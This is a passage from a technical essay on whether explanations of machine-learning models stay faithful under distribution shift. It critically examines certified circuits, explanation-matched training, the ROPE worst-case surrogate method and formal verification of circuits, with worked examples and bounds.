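where $z_\alpha$ is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability $\alpha$. For $\alpha = 0.05$, $\sigma = 0.3$ and $g = 0.01$, this comes to about 4,900 queries, and half the gap would need four times as many. With the sample size chosen in this way, up to a limit of 100,000, the same tree structure appeared in 94 of 100 runs. The formula also shows why the method cannot always succeed. Two trees that compute the same function have a gap of zero, so no number of queries will separate them.

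All 100 synthetic datasets came from one distribution. The 94% therefore measures stability across random samples from that distribution. It does not cover a move to another hospital or the randomness in training $B$. *Approximation Trees* (2018), an earlier method for decision trees, separated variation in the synthetic queries from variation in the original sample. More queries reduce the first kind of variation, but only more real data can reduce the uncertainty about $B$.

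### Certified Circuits

The clearest case of refit stability comes from research on circuits, the parts of a neural network that researchers claim produce a given behaviour, such as recognising crocodiles. To find a circuit, they collect examples of the behaviour, score the network's components on those examples and keep the components with the highest scores. Swapping a few crocodile photos for others can change the result. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a procedure that works with any discovery method of this kind and comes with a mathematical guarantee:

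1. Delete each example at random with probability $p_{\text{del}}$ and run the discovery method on the examples that remain.
2. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component ends up in the circuit.
3. Include a component if its probability of selection is above a threshold $\tau$, and exclude it if its probability of being left out is above $\tau$. Otherwise abstain, which in practice also keeps the component out of the circuit.

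The counts only estimate these probabilities, so the procedure applies a statistical test that keeps the chance of any wrong decision at 0.1%. The guarantee then covers up to $r$ edits to the examples, where an edit adds, removes or replaces one example:

$$r = \left\lfloor \frac{\log(1.5 - \tau)}{\log p_{\text{del}}} \right\rfloor$$

With $\tau = 0.95$ and $p_{\text{del}} = 0.9$, the fraction is $\log 0.55 / \log 0.9 \approx 5.67$, so $r = 5$. If someone alters five examples, the random deletion removes all five with probability $0.9^5 \approx 0.59$, and in those runs the discovery method receives the same data as it would have without the edits. The edits can therefore affect at most 41% of runs. A component with a selection probability above 95% would still have one above 54%, which is a majority, but six edits could lower that probability to 48%.

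The paper's theorem states that the decision on every certified component stays the same within $r$ edits, but the proof shows only that the majority does not flip. A component that falls from 95% to 54% keeps its majority but drops below the threshold, so a new run would abstain and leave it out. Suppose that $p_{\text{del}} = 0.6$, which gives $r = 1$ at the same threshold, and that every run selects a certain component. If someone adds one odd photo whose presence always pushes that component out, the component survives only in the 60% of runs that delete the photo, and it loses its certificate. The proof does rule out that up to $r$ edits turn a certified inclusion into a certified exclusion, or the reverse.

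All of Anani and colleagues' results on shifted data are measurements, not consequences of the theorem. Their main experiments used ResNet-101, an image-recognition network, with 50 photos for each of 100 ImageNet classes and a guarantee against one edit. To test a circuit, they switched off all of the network's 3,840 channels except those in the circuit and measured how often the network still correctly labelled photos of the circuit's own class. The ordinary circuits come from the same discovery method without certification.

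| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuit | Certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, same photos as for discovery | 78% | 83% | 95% |
| ImageNet-C, blurred photos | 57% | 72% | 92% |
| OOD-CV, unusual settings, poses and weather | 20% | 73% | 93% |
| ImageNet-A, natural photos that fool classifiers | 7% | 60% | 94% |
| ImageNet-O, objects outside the network's classes | 81% | 93% | 98% |

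The certified circuits were also smaller, with 27% to 42% of the channels compared with 40% to 70% for the ordinary ones. These differences suggest that unstable components often respond to incidental features. In the circuit for digital watches, for example, the components the procedure dropped responded mostly to hands and wrists.

The table is weak evidence of transfer robustness, however, because it measures accuracy instead of fidelity. On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits are 94% accurate and the full network is 7% accurate, so by the gap bound they give the same label on at most 13% of the photos. A circuit that labels nearly all of these photos correctly explains little about why the network mislabels them. Testing each circuit only on its own class is also a problem, because a crocodile circuit that labelled every photo "crocodile" would score 100%. The 98% on ImageNet-O suggests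 that this problem arises in practice, because those photos show none of the objects that the network has learned to name.

The results also depend on favourable choices of circuit size and network. The table reports each type of circuit at the size that scored best on each test set, and a user without labels from the new data couldn't make that choice. The advantage nearly disappeared on ViT-B/16, an image network with a different architecture, where the best scores of the two types of circuit differed by at most about two percentage points.

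On three tasks for the small language model GPT-2, certified circuits were at least as accurate as ordinary ones and used 2% to 80% fewer connections. Some of these circuits are guaranteed against up to 59 edits. But reaching 59 requires $p_{\text{del}} = 0.99$, which means each run uses an average of one of the dataset's 100 prompts.

Anani and colleagues also reran the whole procedure on the shifted image sets, which tests refit stability beyond the few edits that the theorem covers. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. Certified circuits generally overlapped more across the shift than ordinary circuits did, although on ImageNet-O the overlap varied widely for both kinds. Other researchers have used formal verification to prove that a fixed circuit stays faithful under small changes to its inputs, which is closer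 to transfer robustness.

### Changing the model so that its explanations match

Explanation-matched training instead alters $B$. The standard example is *Are Data-driven Explanations Robust against Out-of-distribution Data?*, in which Li, Qiao and colleagues (2023) studied Grad-CAM heatmaps, which mark the image regions behind a classification. One of their datasets has about 11,000 camera-trap photos of animals from four locations. They trained on three locations and tested on the fourth, rotating which location was held out.

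To score a heatmap, they started from a blurred copy of the photo, restored the pixels in the heatmap's order of importance, and recorded how quickly the model's confidence in the correct animal rose. They call the area under the resulting curve explanation fidelity, though it does not measure the share of matching outputs. For a model with ordinary training, the score averaged 0.778 on familiar locations and 0.584 on unfamiliar ones. The drop was smaller for models trained with GroupDRO (0.742 to 0.597) and IRM (0.612 to 0.520), two methods designed for shifted data. Even when a model named the animal correctly, its heatmap sometimes highlighted branches in the background.

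Li and colleagues wanted the heatmap for an animal to be the same wherever the photo was taken. They couldn't require this directly, since no photo has an exact counterpart at another location. Instead, they took two photos $x$ and $x'$ of the same species from different locations and blended them with a random weight $m$. The heatmap of the blended photo should then equal the blend of the two heatmaps. During training, they added a penalty for any difference:

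$$\min_B \; \text{err}(B) + \lambda\, d\big(e_B(mx + (1-m)x'),\; m\,e_B(x) + (1-m)\,e_B(x')\big) + \gamma\big(\lVert e_B(x)\rVert_1 + \lVert e_B(x')\rVert_1\big)$$

Here $\text{err}(B)$ is the usual training error, and $\lambda$ and $\gamma$ set the strength of the penalties. The last term keeps heatmaps sparse. Without it, a model could satisfy the matching condition with heatmaps that credit every pixel equally, which is another form of the constant rule.

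On unfamiliar locations, the new training raised the heatmap score from 0.584 to 0.644 and accuracy from 46.1% to 53.0%. The heatmaps were still worse than those of the ordinary model on familiar locations. On a second dataset, which combines four photo collections, the score rose from 0.819 to 0.840 and accuracy from 77.5% to 79.5%. In a third test, the model predicted urban land use in one world region after training on the other eight. Li and colleagues compared its feature importances with those of a model that experts had checked, using a similarity measure that runs from −1 to 1. The similarity was −0.113 with ordinary training and 0.471 with the new method.

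One of their control experiments shows why matching explanations cannot be the goal in itself. They kept the sparsity penalty and removed the matching penalty. Compared with ordinary training, the mismatch between explanations still fell by 64%, but the heatmap score dropped from 0.758 to 0.698 and accuracy from 74.6% to 71.2%. The explanations matched better and had become worse. (The size of the full method's own improvement in matching is uncertain. On this test set, the main results put its mismatch at about a fifth of that of ordinary training, while the control experiment puts it at about three quarters.)

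All these comparisons are between different models. They show that training can produce a model whose heatmaps hold up better on new data, which helps a developer who is still building one. A hospital that has bought a finished model can't use the method, and a court that wants to audit its bail model would learn nothing about that model from the explanations of a retrained one.

Later work has taken both approaches. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) changes the model by penalising overlap between the heatmap for the label and the heatmap for a confounder, such as a background that often accompanies the label. *Geometry-Adaptive Explainer for Faithful Dictionary-Based Interpretability under Distribution Shift* (2026) leaves the model unchanged and updates the explanation. Its controlled test used a small neural network and an explainer that rewrites the network's internal activity as a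 combination of simpler parts. As the inputs moved further from the original data, the original explainer's unfaithfulness grew steadily, while the adapted one's stayed near zero.

### When an explanation should change

An explanation should change when $B$ does. Suppose a vendor retrains the hospital's model, and the old and new versions disagree on 20% of all patients. If the old explanation matched the old model on 97% of all patients, it must disagree with the new model on at least 17%. Keeping it for the sake of consistency would mislead the doctors who rely on it.

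Some measures nevertheless treat a changed explanation as a fault. Sengupta and colleagues score model updates, and their score falls whenever explanations differ between two versions of a model. They intend it for small updates that preserve performance, but equal performance doesn't guarantee that the two versions work the same way. *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* describes several models with similarly low error whose explanations differed, sometimes even in which features they ranked as more important. In the example with two equal features, retraining could move $B$ from $x_2$ to $x_1$ without affecting its accuracy on $P$, and a good explanation would have to show the move. So it makes sense to demand the same explanation only when the two versions give the same outputs, including on the shifted data that matter to the user.

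Some summaries also change with the data by definition, even if $B$ stays the same. For example, each output of the model $B(x) = 2x_1$ can be explained by the contribution of $x_1$, which is $2x_1$. This explanation is exactly right for every input, but if the average of $x_1$ rises from 1 in the old data to 3 in the new, the average contribution rises from 2 to 6. Sengupta and colleagues compare average explanations in this way to score robustness to distribution shift. With absolute difference as the distance, their formula gives $1/(1+4) = 0.2$, a poor score even though the explanation is correct. However, they restrict the score to small shifts and, for time series, accept that explanations may change abruptly when the underlying system does.

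Permutation importance has the same property. It measures how much accuracy a model loses when a feature's values are shuffled among the inputs. In a clinic where every patient has asthma, shuffling the asthma feature changes nothing, so its importance is zero, no matter how heavily $B$ relies on it elsewhere. That figure is correct for $B$ on the clinic's patients, but it is misleading if a report attributes it to $B$ without naming the data.

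The choice is hardest when a readable explanation is too simple to describe $B$ everywhere. If $B(x) = x^2$ and inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best straight-line surrogate has a slope of 1. For inputs spread evenly between 1 and 2, the best slope is 3. Both lines are good local summaries of the same model, and a method that returned the same slope for both ranges would be wrong about at least one. A new line will describe the hospital's own patients better. But if doctors at both hospitals have to work from one description of the model, or a regulator has approved a particular rule list, the hospital needs to know how badly the existing explanation fails on the new data.

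## The worst-case definition and how it is computed

If doctors at two hospitals have to share one description of a model, they can choose the one that minimizes the higher of its losses at the two hospitals. Suppose again that $B(x) = x^2$, with inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1 at the first hospital and between 1 and 2 at the second, and that the loss is the squared error. The best line for the first hospital, $x - 1/6$, has an average loss of 0.006 there but 1.34 at the second. The line $2x - 2/3$ has an average loss of 0.089 at both, and every other line has a higher loss at one or both hospitals. A line fitted to either hospital alone would have a sixteenth of that loss at that hospital.

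The general definition has the same form. Write $\mathcal{Q}$ for the shift set, the collection of distributions over which the explanation has to stay faithful. With $\mathcal{C}$ again the explanation class, the optimal robust explanation is

$$E^* = \arg\min_{E \in \mathcal{C}} \; \max_{Q \in \mathcal{Q}} \; L_Q(E)$$

For each candidate $E$, the inner maximization finds the distribution in $\mathcal{Q}$ on which $E$ matches $B$ worst. The outer minimization picks the candidate with the smallest worst-case loss. If the loss is 0 for matching outputs and 1 otherwise, $E^*$ is the explanation with the highest worst-case fidelity. If $\mathcal{Q}$ contains only $P$, the definition reduces to ordinary surrogate fitting. Adding distributions to $\mathcal{Q}$ can raise the worst-case loss for a given $E$ but never lower it, so a worst-case figure means little without its shift set.

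In the example of the two features that are always equal on $P$, the rules $\mathbb{1}[x_1 \geq 0]$ and $\mathbb{1}[x_2 \geq 0]$ fit equally well on $P$, so ordinary fitting gives no basis for choosing between them. The worst-case definition selects the $x_2$ rule if $\mathcal{Q}$ also contains the distribution in which the features are independent. Because $B$ tests $x_2$, that rule has a worst-case loss of 0, compared with 0.5 for the $x_1$ rule.

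$E^*$ is hard to compute because $\mathcal{Q}$ usually contains infinitely many distributions, and finding the worst one is itself an optimisation problem that has to be solved again whenever $E$ changes.

### Shifts that move every input together

Lakkaraju and colleagues turned this definition into a method, ROPE ("RObust Post hoc Explanations"). Their shifts add the same vector $\delta$ to every input, so the shifted distribution $P_\delta$ is the distribution of $x + \delta$ when $x$ is drawn from $P$. If $\delta$ adds 5 to age and leaves every other feature unchanged, $P_\delta$ is the original population with everyone five years older. The shift set is $\{P_\delta : \delta \in \Delta\}$, where $\Delta$ is the set of permitted vectors.

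Their choice of $\Delta$ starts from what readers want to know. Someone who studies an explanation often asks how the output would change if a handful of features changed, for example whether a defendant would get a different score if only the recorded ethnicity were different. That suggests limiting the number of features that change, written $\lVert\delta\rVert_0$, to some $s_0$, and limiting the size of each change to $\delta_{\max}$:

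$$\tilde{\Delta} = \{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_0 \leq s_0,\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \delta_{\max}\}$$

where $\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty$ is the largest component of $\delta$, ignoring signs. This set is awkward to search because it isn't convex, meaning that a point halfway between two permitted shifts may not be permitted. With $s_0 = 1$, the shifts $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$ are both allowed, but their midpoint $(0.5, 0.5)$ changes two features. ROPE therefore limits the sum of the absolute changes, $\lVert\delta\rVert_1$, instead of their number:

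$$\Delta = \{\delta : \lVert\delta\rVert_1 \leq s_0,\; \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty \leq \delta_{\max}\}$$

This set is a convex polytope, a region with flat sides, so standard software can quickly maximise a linear function over it. The substitution is a heuristic borrowed from regression, where penalising the sum of the coefficients' absolute values tends to set many of them to zero.

The set $\Delta$ contains $\tilde{\Delta}$ only if $\delta_{\max} \leq 1$, although Lakkaraju and colleagues write that it always does. A shift that changes $s_0$ features by $\delta_{\max}$ each has $\lVert\delta\rVert_1 = s_0\,\delta_{\max}$, which exceeds $s_0$ when $\delta_{\max} > 1$. With $s_0 = 1$ and $\delta_{\max} = 5$, a user who measures age in years would expect the explanation to withstand a five-year shift, but $\Delta$ permits only one year. If $\delta_{\max}$ is well below 1, $\Delta$ is much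 larger than intended. With $s_0 = 2$ and $\delta_{\max} = 0.1$, twenty features can change by the full amount at once. Limiting the sum to $s_0\,\delta_{\max}$ would avoid both problems and give the smallest convex set that contains $\tilde{\Delta}$. The two limits are equal when $\delta_{\max} = 1$, as with the yes-or-no features from which the argument for $\Delta$ starts.

Shifting a yes-or-no feature can produce invalid values. Adding 1 to the asthma feature changes 0 to 1 for patients without asthma, but it changes 1 to 2 for patients who have it, and 2 is not a possible value.

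### From one worst shift to a separate one for each input

Even with a convex $\Delta$, finding the single worst $\delta$ is hard, because each candidate has to be judged by its effect on the whole population. ROPE replaces the problem with an easier one by means of a lemma:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} L_{P_\delta}(E) \;\leq\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big[\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \ell\big(E(x+\delta),\, B(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

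The left side is the loss under the worst shift of the whole population. The right side is the average of the losses under each input's own worst shift.

The proof uses the fact that drawing from $P_\delta$ is the same as drawing $x$ from $P$ and adding $\delta$, so $L_{P_\delta}(E)$ is the average of $\ell(E(x+\delta), B(x+\delta))$ over $x$ drawn from $P$. For any $\delta$ in $\Delta$, the loss at each $x$ is at most the largest loss that any shift in $\Delta$ can cause there. Averaging over $x$ shows that $L_{P_\delta}(E)$ is at most the average of these largest losses, which is the right side of the inequality. This holds for every $\delta$ in $\Delta$, including the worst one.

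ROPE minimises the right side. If the right side is small, the true worst case is small too, but the true worst case can be small when the right side is not. Suppose there is one feature, $P$ puts half its mass on 0 and half on 10, shifts lie between −1 and 1, and $E$ and $B$ disagree only at the points 1 and 9. A shift of +1 moves the inputs to 1 and 11, and a shift of −1 moves them to −1 and 9. In both cases the models disagree on half the inputs. No other shift causes any disagreement, so the true worst case is 0.5. The bound lets each input shift separately, so the input at 0 can move to 1 while the input at 10 moves to 9, which makes the bound 1.

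The gap can be much wider. If 100 equally likely inputs are far apart and each has a disagreement at a different value of $\delta$, the true worst case is 0.01, but the bound is still 1.

Minimising the bound instead of the worst case can select a different explanation. Suppose the inputs 0, 10 and 20 each have probability 1/3, and $E_1$ disagrees with $B$ only at 1, 9 and 20. The three inputs reach these points under different shifts (+1, −1 and 0 respectively), so any single shift produces a disagreement for at most one input. The worst case is therefore 1/3, but the bound is 1. Suppose $E_2$ disagrees with $B$ everywhere within 1 of the points 0 and 10, and nowhere near 20. Its worst case and its bound are both 2/3. The definition selects $E_1$, whereas minimising the bound selects $E_2$.

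Whether that is a mistake depends on which shifts the user cares about, because the bound is the exact worst case for a larger set of shifts. In this larger set, each input $x$ moves by its own vector $\delta(x)$, chosen freely from $\Delta$. The loss on the resulting distribution is the average of $\ell$ at $x + \delta(x)$, which is never more than the right side of the lemma and equals it when every $\delta(x)$ is the worst vector for its $x$. In the first example, this set includes the distribution with half its mass on 1 and half on 9, and $E$ and $B$ disagree at both points.

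The larger set is known in robust optimisation as an ∞-Wasserstein ball. It contains every distribution obtained from $P$ by moving each bit of probability no further than a fixed distance. The survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) gives the equality for distances based on any norm. This covers ROPE, because $\Delta$ is the unit ball of the norm $\max(\lVert\delta\rVert_1/s_0,\ \lVert\delta\rVert_\infty/\delta_{\max})$. A version in *Adversarial Risk Bounds via Function Transformation* (2018) requires the loss to be continuous or to take finitely many values. Fidelity meets the second condition because its loss is always 0 or 1.

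The larger set also seems the better model of real change. When a bail model moves to a new state, some kinds of defendant get older and others younger, rather than all ageing by the same number of years. The larger set can contain the shift that Lakkaraju and colleagues use to motivate ROPE, in which two perfectly correlated features become independent. No single vector can produce that shift, since adding a constant to either feature leaves them perfectly correlated. But suppose the features are both 1 or both −1, with equal probability, and $\Delta$ allows a change of 2 in one feature. Changing the sign of $x_2$ for half the inputs in each group then makes the features independent. So the quantity that ROPE minimises covers the motivating example, although the definition it came from does not.

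### What the worst case implies about single features

Readers of a linear model or a rule list usually want to know what each feature does. Ordinary fidelity can't support such readings, as the two equal features show. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the worst-case version can. Suppose outputs are numbers, the loss is the absolute difference, and the right side of the lemma is at most $\varepsilon$. Let $u_i$ be the vector with 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, so that $x + c\,u_i$ is the input $x$ with feature $i$ raised by $c$. If $c\,u_i$ belongs to $\Delta$, then

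$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim P}\Big|\big[E(x + c\,u_i) - E(x)\big] - \big[B(x + c\,u_i) - B(x)\big]\Big| \;\leq\; 2\varepsilon$$

The first bracket is the effect on $E$ of changing the feature, and the second is the effect on $B$. To prove the inequality, we regroup the four terms as $[E(x + c\,u_i) - B(x + c\,u_i)] - [E(x) - B(x)]$. The absolute value of this difference is at most the sum of the absolute values of the two new brackets, which are the loss at $x$ shifted by $c\,u_i$ and the loss at $x$ with no shift. Both shifts are in $\Delta$, so each loss is at most the worst loss for that $x$, which averages at most $\varepsilon$.

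The factor of 2 is unavoidable because if $E$ is too high by $\varepsilon$ before the change and too low by $\varepsilon$ after it, the two effects differ by exactly $2\varepsilon$. The proof also assumes more than necessary. It uses only two shifts, each applied to the whole population, so a bound of $\varepsilon$ on the original worst case, with one vector for everyone, would be enough.

For a linear explanation, the result puts an error bar on each coefficient. Suppose $B$ produces a risk score between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, and $E$ adds 0.02 for each year of age. If $\Delta$ allows a change of five years, that change raises $E$ by 0.10, so its average effect on $B$ must lie between 0.04 and 0.16. Adding five years of age therefore raises $B$'s risk score on average, though perhaps not for every patient.

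The same reasoning applies to features that $E$ omits, such as asthma in the imagined surrogate for the pneumonia network. Changing a patient's asthma status has no effect on that surrogate, so its average effect on $B$ can be at most $2\varepsilon$. If the network lowered the predicted risk by 0.1 for having asthma, then no explanation without asthma could have an $\varepsilon$ below 0.05. (Here the stronger assumption, with a separate shift for each input, does matter. The change has to be +1 for patients without asthma and −1 for those with it.)

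The proposition is less informative when $\varepsilon$ is large, as it can be for a simple explanation. In ROPE's experiments, a single logistic model gave a different label from a five-layer neural network on 30% to 43% of inputs before any shift. For labels coded as 0 and 1, $2\varepsilon$ is then at least 0.6, so the proposition would allow a feature to affect the two models differently on most inputs.

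### Fitting linear explanations by adversarial training

ROPE has one algorithm for explanations with adjustable numerical parameters, such as linear models, and another for rules. The first adapts adversarial training, a technique for making classifiers resistant to small, malicious changes in their inputs. Let $E_\theta$ be the explanation with parameters $\theta$, and let $J(\theta; x) = \ell(E_\theta(x), B(x))$ be its loss at $x$. The algorithm repeats three steps:

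1. Draw an input $x$ from the original data.
2. Look for the shift $\delta^*$ in $\Delta$ that makes $J(\theta; x + \delta)$ largest.
3. Adjust $\theta$ slightly to reduce the loss at $x + \delta^*$.

The second step is the hard one, because $J$ may have many peaks. ROPE approximates $J$ near $x$ by a flat slope, $J(\theta; x + \delta) \approx J(\theta; x) + g \cdot \delta$, where $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. Only the last term depends on $\delta$, so the task becomes

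$$\delta^* = \arg\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; g \cdot \delta$$

This is a linear program, and for this $\Delta$ it can be solved by hand. The solution moves the feature with the largest absolute gradient by $\delta_{\max}$ in the direction that raises the loss, then the feature with the next largest, and so on until the total change reaches $s_0$. With $g = (0.5, -2, 1)$, $s_0 = 1$ and $\delta_{\max} = 0.6$, the solution is $\delta^* = (0, -0.6, 0.4)$. It never needs to change more than $s_0/\delta_{\max}$ features, rounded up. When $\delta_{\max} = 1$, this is the original limit of $s_0$ features, so replacing the count with a sum does little harm here.

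The slope only approximates how the loss changes, so the shift it suggests may be far from the worst. Suppose there is one feature, $\Delta$ is the interval from −1 to 1, $E$ always returns 0, and $B(x) = 0.1 + 0.1x - 0.6x^2$. With squared loss, the slope of the loss at $x = 0$ is slightly positive, so the linear program returns $\delta^* = 1$, where the loss is 0.16, even though the loss at $\delta = -1$ is 0.36.

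A worse failure is possible where $E$ and $B$ agree exactly. Squared loss has its minimum there, so its gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which shifts would increase the loss. This happens at every input in a numerical version of the motivating example, where $B(x) = x_2$, $E(x) = x_1$ and the two features are equal on $P$. In practice, training from a random starting point will rarely reach exact agreement, and even a tiny disagreement leads to a full-sized shift because the linear program uses only the direction of the gradient.

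The gradient itself is a bigger problem for a method meant for black boxes. In ordinary adversarial training, the correct label stays fixed while the input moves. ROPE compares $E$ with $B$ at the shifted input, so $B$'s output moves too. For squared loss and a linear explanation with weights $w$, the gradient is

$$g = 2\,\big(E(x) - B(x)\big)\,\big(w - \nabla B(x)\big)$$

and $\nabla B(x)$ is the gradient of the black box. Someone who can only query $B$ doesn't have it. Neither the paper by Lakkaraju and colleagues nor its appendix explains how to obtain it. The user could estimate it by changing one feature at a time and querying $B$ again, which costs one extra query per feature at every training step.

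For some black boxes, even the exact gradient would not help. Lakkaraju and colleagues also tested random forests and boosted trees, whose outputs are constant except where an input crosses a threshold, so $\nabla B(x)$ is zero almost everywhere. The formula then reduces to $g = 2\,(E(x) - B(x))\,w$, which is zero for every feature that $E$ ignores. The search can still reveal that $E$ relies on a feature $B$ does not use, by changing that feature while $B$'s output stays the same, but it will never change a feature that $E$ ignores. The code for "mixed hyperlipidemia", rare at the first of the two healthcare providers and common at the second, could be such a feature. If $B$ relied on it and $E$ did not, $E$'s fidelity to $B$ at the first provider could be high, and the search would not add the code to more patients' records.

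The lemma replaces the worst-case loss with an upper bound. The linear step then finds a shift that may not be the worst, so the loss computed there is at most the bound and often less. The final training loss could therefore be higher or lower than the true worst case, and a low value doesn't guarantee that the worst-case loss is low.

### Fitting rules with sampled shifts

Rules have no parameters that can be adjusted slightly, so gradient methods don't apply. For these, ROPE uses decision sets, which are unordered collections of rules such as "if age ≥ 45 and prior arrests ≥ 2, then high risk". Each rule consists of a condition $s_i$ and a label $c_i$. Earlier methods chose at most $m$ rules from a pool of candidates to maximise

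$$\lambda \cdot \text{cover}(E) - \text{disagree}(E)$$

where $\text{cover}(E)$ is the share of inputs that satisfy at least one condition, and $\text{disagree}(E)$ adds up, over the rules, the share of inputs that satisfy the rule's condition but to which $B$ gives a different label. ROPE draws $k$ shifts $\delta^1, \dots, \delta^k$ at random from $\Delta$ and makes the second term stricter:

$$\text{disagree}(E) = \sum_i \Pr_{x \sim P}\big[\,s_i(x) \text{ holds, and } B(x + \delta^j) \neq c_i \text{ for some } j\,\big]$$

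A rule now counts as wrong on an input if any of the $k$ shifts makes $B$ give a different label. This version requires no gradient, so it works with a true black box.

The computation first loses its worst-case guarantee when it samples shifts, because the worst of the $k$ sampled shifts may be milder than the worst in $\Delta$. If 1% of possible shifts would reveal a disagreement at some input, 100 random shifts include none of them with probability $0.99^{100} \approx 37\%$, and 300 include none with probability about 5%.

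The formula also checks each rule's condition at the original input $x$ but $B$'s label at the shifted input $x + \delta^j$, so it can count disagreements even for an exact copy of $B$. Suppose $B$ labels people high risk from the age of 50, and shifts of up to five years in either direction all occur in the sample. An exact copy of $B$ has two rules, "age ≥ 50, high risk" and "age < 50, low risk". For a patient aged 52, the first rule applies. A shift of −5 takes the patient to 47, where $B$'s label is low risk, so the formula counts a disagreement even though the copy would also return low risk at 47.

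Everyone aged 45 to 54 counts as a disagreement whichever label $E$ gives them, because shifts can move them to either side of 50. ROPE's objective therefore gives the exact copy the same score as any pair of rules with a threshold from 45 to 55. Under the original definition, the copy has a worst-case loss of zero, but rules with a threshold of 45 disagree with $B$ on everyone whose shifted age is between 45 and 49.

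Lakkaraju and colleagues accept the approximation because it makes the objective submodular, meaning that a rule adds no more to a larger collection than to a smaller one. Coverage has this property because a new rule covers fewer new inputs when other rules already cover many. The disagreement term is a plain sum over rules, because whether a condition holds at $x$ doesn't depend on the other rules.

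Finding the best collection is still NP-hard, so ROPE uses an approximate local search that adds, removes or swaps rules as long as the objective improves. When the only constraint is the limit on the number of rules, the search is guaranteed to reach about a quarter of the best possible value.

This guarantee is weaker than it sounds. It requires an objective that is never negative, so the proof adds a large constant. The constant doesn't change which collection is best, as noted in a footnote in the paper, but it makes a quarter of the best value easier to reach. Suppose the user allows ten rules. Their combined disagreement can't exceed 10, so a constant of 10 keeps the objective from going negative for any permitted collection. With $\lambda = 5$, the value used in the experiments, a perfect explanation would score 15, and a quarter of that is 3.75. The empty collection scores 10, so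 an algorithm that returned no rules would satisfy the guarantee.

### Checking a region exactly

A different approach gives up the average over inputs and asks for a proof. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, apply it to circuits. To run a circuit on its own, they fix all other components of the network to constant values, usually zero. Let $B$ be the full network, $E$ the circuit, and $Z$ a region made up of small boxes around some chosen inputs, each containing every input whose features all lie within a distance $\rho$ of the chosen one. The circuit is input-robust if

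$$\lVert E(z) - B(z) \rVert \leq \varepsilon \quad \text{for every } z \in Z$$

With this norm as the loss, the condition is equivalent to $L_Q(E) \leq \varepsilon$ for every distribution $Q$ whose inputs all lie in $Z$. It is therefore a worst-case definition over a very large set of shifts, including distributions concentrated on a single bad input. The feature-effect result also becomes stronger, because the change in $E$ between any two inputs in $Z$ differs from the change in $B$ by at most $2\varepsilon$, without any averaging. Anani and colleagues offer a different kind of guarantee, which concerns edits to the examples used to discover a circuit.

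Sampling cannot establish the condition, because $Z$ contains infinitely many inputs. Hadad and colleagues instead use a neural-network verifier, a program that either proves that a network's outputs satisfy a stated property for all inputs in a region or finds a counterexample. Verifiers normally handle one network at a time, so the researchers combine the full network and a copy of the circuit, with the other components fixed, into a single network in which both parts receive the same input. For a task with ten classes, the combined network has 20 outputs, ten from each part. The verifier then checks whether any input in $Z$ makes the two scores for the correct class differ by more than $\varepsilon$.

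For networks made of piecewise-linear parts, such as ReLU units, a verifier can in principle find an exact answer. But the problem is NP-hard, so verifiers usually start by enclosing the possible outputs in bounds that are easy to compute. If every output within the bounds satisfies the property, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and tries again until it reaches an answer or runs out of time.

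To find a small circuit, Hadad and colleagues start with the whole network and go through its components one by one, from the last layers to the first. They remove a component if the verifier can prove within 45 seconds that the remaining circuit is still input-robust. For comparison, they ran the same procedure with a simpler test that checked the scores only on the chosen inputs, three images at a time. They then used the verifier to check how many of the resulting circuits were robust over the whole region.

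| Task | Components in the network | Sampled circuit: size | Sampled circuits that are robust | Certified circuit: size | Time per certified circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Small photos (CIFAR-10) | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
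| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |

All certified circuits are robust by construction. Most sampled circuits, which passed on the chosen inputs, failed on nearly identical ones. Certified circuits needed only one to three more components on average. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second.

The tolerances are generous, though. The circuit's score for the correct class could differ from the network's by up to 2 for digits and photos, and by up to 5 for traffic signs. These scores are logarithmic, so if the other scores stay the same, a difference of 2 changes the odds of the correct class by a factor of about 7, and a difference of 5 by a factor of about 150. The test also doesn't check the other classes' scores, so a certified circuit may still predict a different class from the network. On the digits, Hadad and colleagues tried a criterion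 that protects the predicted class's lead over the runner-up, and 73% of the sampled circuits passed. Only 6% passed when no class's score could differ by more than 4.

When Hadad and colleagues halved the size of the region for digits, from $\rho = 0.01$ to 0.005, the share of robust circuits rose from 19% to 46%. This contradicts their claim that "even infinitesimal perturbations" break the sampled circuits. Both the circuit and the network change continuously with the input, so a circuit that is strictly within the tolerance at the chosen inputs must stay within it for some distance around them.

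Requiring robustness over a larger region of shifts can produce circuits that include nearly the whole network, which are faithful but explain very little. At $\rho = 0.05$, none of the sampled circuits for digits were robust, and the certified circuits contained 28.8 of the 31 neurons on average. For aircraft taxiing, doubling the region to $\rho = 0.01$ left 7.9 of the 8 filters in the circuit.

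Setting all other components to zero may put the network in a state that no real input produces, and a circuit that is faithful under that setting may not be faithful under another. Hadad and colleagues therefore define a second guarantee, in which the chosen inputs stay fixed and the other components take any values that some input in the region would give them. Depending on the task, 38% to 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed this test, as did 33% to 63% of those found with each component's average value.

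### How far exact checking reaches

The networks in these experiments are tiny by current standards. The digit network has 10,479 parameters, whereas large language models have billions. Hadad and colleagues acknowledge that verifiers can't yet handle state-of-the-art models, but expect their method to scale as verifiers improve.

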